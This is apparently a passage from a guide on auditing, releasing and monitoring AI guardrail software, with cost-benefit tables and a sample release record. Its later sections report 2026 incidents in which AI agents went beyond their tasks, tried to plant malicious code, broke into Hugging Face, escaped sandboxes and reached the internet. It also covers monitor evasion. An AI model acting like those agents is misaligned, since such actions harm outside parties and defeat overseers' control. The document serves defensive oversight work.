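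The White House accord comes closest to requiring a review of safety software, but it is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, and a board committee receives the results. The signatories have not yet agreed on standards, so a company could satisfy the wording with a thorough code audit or a few days of interviews. ITPro reports that OpenAI's assessors may receive source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, so its programme could include real audits of safety tools.

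None of this requires the guardrail company in the example to do anything, assuming its chatbot isn't part of a regulated product. The company doesn't train frontier models and hasn't signed the accord. Unless a customer or insurer insists on a review, the company has to decide for itself whether one is worth the delay.

### The case for deploying now

The strongest reason to deploy a prototype early is that harm continues while everyone waits. Suppose a company's AI agents sometimes delete files or break settings. A prototype monitor would prevent 60 units of harm a week, where a unit could be an hour that staff spend on repairs. An outside audit takes six weeks, and the company will pay for it either way. It only has to decide whether to switch the monitor on now or after the audit. Waiting costs:

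60 × 6 = 360 units

There is also a 30% chance that the prototype has a flaw that would cause a loss, L, during those six weeks. If the audit would find the flaw and the company would repair it before launch, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × L. Waiting is better only if:

0.3 × L > 360, so L > 1,200 units

That is as much harm as the monitor prevents in 20 weeks. Many prototypes probably have no flaw that could do so much damage in six weeks, and requiring an audit before deploying those would do more harm than good.

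More realistic assumptions can strengthen the case for early deployment. If the audit has only a 70% chance of finding the flaw, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.21 × L, so it is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 1,714. If repairs also take two weeks, waiting loses 480 units and L must exceed about 2,286.

Early use can also show which tools are worth auditing. If a research group builds ten prototypes and keeps two, auditing all ten before anyone uses them costs about five times as much as auditing the two. Users find faults that formal checks miss, including most of the silent failures in Wu's agent system. The alternative to a flawed monitor is often no monitor, so a company that waits for an audit may leave its agents unmonitored for longer.

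This argument supports deploying before an audit is finished. It gives much less support to never having one. Waiting costs 360 units once, but an unrepaired flaw can go on causing harm. If it causes the same loss in every six-week period, the expected loss over a year is:

0.3 × (52 / 6) × L = 2.6 × L

Waiting six weeks for an audit is better than a year of unaudited use if L exceeds about 138 units, before counting the audit's price. An organisation that uses the first calculation to justify starting early should therefore book the audit at the same time, because otherwise six weeks of unaudited use can easily become a year.

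### What makes a flaw more expensive

The calculation depends mostly on L, which is hard to estimate. The 30% figure is also invented. The quick review of the 25 open-source projects suggests that serious flaws in a prototype are quite possible, but only some will cause damage within six weeks.

False confidence can make the loss much larger. If the flaw makes the monitor miss everything while it appears to work, the company loses the 360 units of protection it expected over six weeks. If staff have also stopped making their own checks, the company loses the protection those checks gave. It may also give the agents riskier work because it believes someone would notice a problem.

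Wide access creates a different risk, because an attacker can use the monitor's credentials to reach other systems. The table compares these situations, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | L over six weeks | Expected loss (30% of L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor fails silently, but staff continue their own checks | 360 | 108 | Deploy now |
| Staff also stop checks that prevented 40 units of harm a week | 360 + 240 = 600 | 180 | Deploy now |
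| The company also gives agents riskier work, which causes 120 more units a week that a working monitor would have prevented | 600 + 720 = 1,320 | 396 | Wait |
| Staff continue their checks, but the monitor holds powerful credentials, and the flaw gives an attacker a 20% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm | 360 + 2,000 = 2,360 | 708 | Wait |

In the last case, the average hides the danger because the attack probably won't happen during the six weeks, but if it does, it costs almost 28 times as much as waiting. A company that deploys early will therefore usually avoid the attack and may conclude that audits are unnecessary.

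The company also has to count harm to other people. It gets most of the benefit of an early start, but outsiders may suffer much of the loss. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI confined its agents. If half of L falls on outsiders and the company ignores that half, it will wait only if L is at least 2,400 units, twice the correct threshold.

A company can often reduce L instead of waiting. In the case with powerful credentials, an engineer could give the monitor a key that only lets it read transcripts. If this cut the most harm an attacker could do from 10,000 units to 500, L would fall to 460 and the expected loss to 138, so the company could deploy the monitor now. A limited release or shadow mode can also reduce the possible loss, but it delays some of the benefit. Staff should continue their own checks until the audit is finished, even if the monitor seems to work well.

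## Deciding whether to release and when to review again

By launch week, the guardrail company has an audit report with a fix review, load and detection results, and an engineering review. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining problems are small enough to launch with. The company should write down its launch conditions before the results arrive, because a team that sets them ten days before launch will be tempted to accept whatever is still broken.

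### Findings that block release

Severity ratings work poorly for silent failures, so it is safer to base the release decision on the requirements in the scope. A finding blocks release if it could break one of those requirements and the reviewers have not confirmed a fix. The table applies this rule to five invented findings.

| Finding | Rating | Requirement at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
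| An empty cell in the rules spreadsheet switches off the filter | Medium | No message reaches the chatbot without a genuine verdict | Blocks release |
| A customer's logged message can run as a script in an administrator's browser | High | Only authorised staff can switch off the filter | Blocks release |
| Nobody has tested whether staff can restore an old rule file | None | Unknown | Blocks release until someone runs the test |
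| If one of the two filter servers fails at the evening peak, some customers get a prepared answer | None | None | Can launch if someone accepts the risk in writing |
| A tool that runs only on developers' laptops uses a package with a known flaw | Low | None | Can launch, with a repair date |

Before releasing the software with minor findings unfixed, the company should ask the reviewers whether any of them would be serious in combination. For example, a page that reveals staff usernames and a login form that allows unlimited password guesses are each small problems, but together they could give an attacker access to the administrator panel.

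### Confirming the repairs

When engineers call a flaw fixed, they may mean that they changed the source code, published a new version or installed it on the servers. These steps can be months apart, so checking only the source code can give the false impression that users are safe. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, but no new version was released at the time because nobody knew the bug was a security problem.

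The reviewers should repeat the original attack on the version that will go live, by every route they know. The company can turn the attack into an automatic test that runs before each later release. After its audit, the Gradio team added security tests and fuzzing to its test suite, and Hugging Face also uses a code scanner to keep old flaws from coming back. If a repair changes how long a check takes, the testers should repeat the load test too.

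### Accepting a remaining risk

The person who accepts a risk should have authority over the service and answer for the harm it might cause, but should not be responsible for the launch date. The auditor should not accept the risk either, since an auditor who has approved a flaw has a reason to play it down in the next audit.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisers can give an unwelcome opinion without having to defend the launch date. However, leadership makes the final decision before launch and is under the most commercial pressure, so the arrangement depends on the board committee being willing to object.

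A useful acceptance states the problem in words a non-engineer can understand, what limits the damage for now, and when the acceptance expires. For the server finding, it could read: "If one filter server fails at the evening peak, about 1,050 customers an hour will get a prepared answer. We accept this until the third server arrives on 1 June." Without a date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent. A company has more right to accept a risk to its own sales than a risk to strangers.

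### Between full release and none

The company can also release the guardrail in a limited form.

| Option | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Wrongly blocking customers; surprises from real traffic | The tool stops nothing while it runs this way |
| A small share of traffic | A fault that affects everyone at once | Rare faults take longer to appear, and high load stays untested |
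| Reduced privileges | Damage from a hijacked or faulty tool | Some functions are missing, and staff may find ways round the limits |
| Use beside an older safeguard | Harmful messages that only the new filter misses | More false alarms, more delay and two systems to maintain |

Shadow mode is best at finding false alarms. At the rates in the detection example, a week in shadow mode would flag about 70,000 harmless messages without refusing any of them, and staff could read a sample to see what triggers the filter. Shadow mode can't show how people behave once the filter blocks them, such as whether they reword the message and try again. A tool in shadow mode also reads real messages, so it needs its security audit before shadow mode starts.

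Releasing to a small share of traffic limits how many people a fault can reach, but the company also finds faults more slowly. If a fault affects one message in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes about seven hours at full traffic, but six days at a 5% share. The company should choose 5% of customer accounts rather than 5% of messages. If it chooses by message, a user whose message the new filter blocks can resend it and will probably avoid the filter.

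Reduced privileges suit monitors and agents particularly well. A chatbot, for example, could answer questions for its first month without being able to issue refunds. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. These limits tend to loosen as people ask for exceptions, so someone has to keep a list of current permissions.

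If an older filter already exists, the gateway can block a message if either filter flags it. Suppose the old filter misses 20% of harmful messages and the new one misses 5%. Together they miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if the old filter misses everything the new one does. Using both filters also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and mostly different ones, the chatbot refuses nearly 20,000 harmless messages a day. Messages that only one filter flags are good ones for staff to read.

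Large developers also release in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: research, employee use, and public use. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring early on, when it knows least about how the model behaves. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this approach, which is some evidence that a model can fail to advance.

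### What to measure after launch

Staff should keep using the verdict count and the harmful test message from the failure analysis. They should also track how many messages the filter flags, which averages about 456 an hour in the example. If it flags only 20 in a busy hour, it has probably stopped working properly, even if every server appears healthy.

Someone who reads 300 random messages a day from those the filter let through would find a harmful one about once every two months. They would find more by reading messages that scored just below the blocking threshold, or by running a slower, more accurate filter over the day's traffic at night.

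The company should decide in advance which results will make it withdraw the guardrail or take the chatbot offline. For example, it might investigate after a single message without a verdict, and stop the service if two test messages in a row reach the chatbot.

### Why a review expires

A review can become outdated even if nobody changes the software. In July 2026, agents misused the internet access that AISI had given them. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had judged this access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

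AI models' hacking ability can improve suddenly. AISI built a simulated company network with strong security controls as its hardest hacking test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders and the models had no cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any real company. But a sandbox review that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker is now weak evidence that the sandbox would contain its successors.

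The safest approach is to list the changes that end a review's validity, along with the smallest check that would restore it.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| New filter model or chatbot model | Detection rate, delay, the chatbot's response to messages that get through | Detection and load tests; inspection of the new file |
| New tool access | The list of attackers and what each could reach | Updated threat model and a review of the new connection |
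| New dependency | Who can change the code that runs on the servers | Review of its source, fixed version and access to credentials |
| Changed configuration | Timeouts, exempt accounts, the blocking score | Automatic tests, plus a reviewer if the change exceeds agreed limits |
| Higher traffic | The share of verdicts that arrive in time | New load test before the peak reaches the tested limit |
| More capable monitored agent | Whether the monitor notices it and the sandbox holds it | New attack test using an agent at least as capable |

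A company that changes its rule files every week can agree with the reviewers on limits for changes made without them, since it can't call them in each time. For example, if the detection test covered blocking scores from 0.70 to 0.85, staff can move the score within that range after the automatic tests pass. A score of 0.90 would need a new detection test.

These triggers work only if the company knows which version the reviewers examined. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* takes four questions from change management: which version ran, which configuration applied, who approved it, and what changed. The commit, settings and hashes in the scope statement cover most of the first two. The company also needs a list of exact dependency versions and a dated log of changes and approvals. After launch day, a program can repeat the comparison with the live servers daily.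 The record should also name the chatbot model or agent behind the guardrail. Since it isn't part of the safety software, another team may upgrade it without telling anyone.

### Two decisions to resume work

AISI and OpenAI both stopped risky work after incidents in 2026 and resumed around 1 October.

AISI's incident involved 122 runs of one evaluation. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions outside their task, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm to real people, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

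- Staff would have to justify giving agents internet access, and finer network controls would limit that access.
- Monitoring would watch evaluations as they ran and could flag or block actions.
- Evaluation designs would assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, with extra checks that each task could be solved as intended.

The second promise answers a criticism from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security authority, which warned after the summer's incidents that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase of the work.

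Because AISI had published its conditions in August, outsiders could compare them with what it reported in October. But an organisation can add the monitoring it promised and still miss things. The NCSC helped with the work, so its support isn't an independent inspection. AISI had also said that it intended METR to review the incident, but it did not make this a condition for resuming. On 23 October, three weeks after the restart, AISI published its analysis of why the model behaved as it did, according to its list of publications.

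After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code. By late August it was extending its monitoring to more training and evaluation work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But in September, an agent in training used a configuration error to reach a chatbot on the internet. After this second failure, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

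During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to break out of its rebuilt environment, as it explained on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from, according to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left a few services connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

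These tests are good evidence that OpenAI looked hard, since they found serious problems in defences that it had already strengthened. But the company's reassurance is only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or routes that a monitor would notice only after the agent had got out. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the nearest outside check, the METR and Redwood review of its monitoring, had ended seven weeks before training resumed.

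| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Three changes, published in August | No internet access during frontier training; repairs to the flaws found in testing; better monitoring and shutdown |
| Who checked | AISI's own teams, with support from the NCSC | OpenAI, using its own models |
| What it published | An incident report, an update on the changes, and a later analysis of the model's behaviour | A general account of the tests, three weeks after the restart |
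| What remained undone | Later phases of the security work, and the evaluations it had not yet resumed | A wider review of past agent activity; METR and Redwood had not verified earlier fixes to the monitoring |

OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until the company itself considers its safeguards adequate. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on its framework, but a published safety case would let outsiders see which claims rest on tests and which on judgement.

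US government guidance came too late for both decisions. On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Before restarting agents, organisations should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work. They should also have independent auditors assess these protections. The company in the example can follow the same steps whenever it takes its chatbot offline after a fault.

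### The release record

The release record states the decision and its limits on one page, so an on-call engineer or a later reviewer doesn't have to search five reports. All the details below are invented, and they assume that the company added a second filter server after the load test and tested again.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 1.4, with the full commit identifier and hashes of the rule files, filter model and dependency list attached |
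| Settings | Blocking score 0.80; staff may move it between 0.70 and 0.85 |
| Protected system | Customer chatbot, model version 3.2; it can look up orders but cannot issue refunds |
| Checks done | Security audit, six person-weeks, with a fix review on this version; load test; engineering review; detection test, in which the filter caught 285 of 300 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 20 of 2,000 harmless ones |
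| Not checked | The supplier's training process; the cloud provider's hardware |
| Open findings | 1. The filter refuses about 10,000 harmless messages a day; accepted until 1 May. 2. If one filter server fails at the evening peak, about 1,050 customers an hour get a prepared answer; accepted until 1 June. 3. A developer tool uses a package with a known flaw; repair due by 1 April. |
| Load limit | 30 messages a second with two filter servers, or 13 with one; fewer than 0.1% of verdicts were late at these rates |
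| Failure behaviour | Fails closed: if no verdict arrives within one second, the customer gets a prepared answer and the gateway logs the case |
| Release stage | 5% of customer accounts from 1 March 2027; all accounts from 15 March if no message reaches the chatbot without a verdict |
| Owner | Head of customer operations, who accepted the open findings in writing on 26 February and is not responsible for the launch date |
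| Who can stop it | The engineer on call, without asking anyone |
| Expires | On 1 September 2027, or earlier if the company changes the filter or chatbot model, gives the chatbot a new tool, adds a dependency, moves a setting outside its limits, or sees traffic above 24 messages a second |
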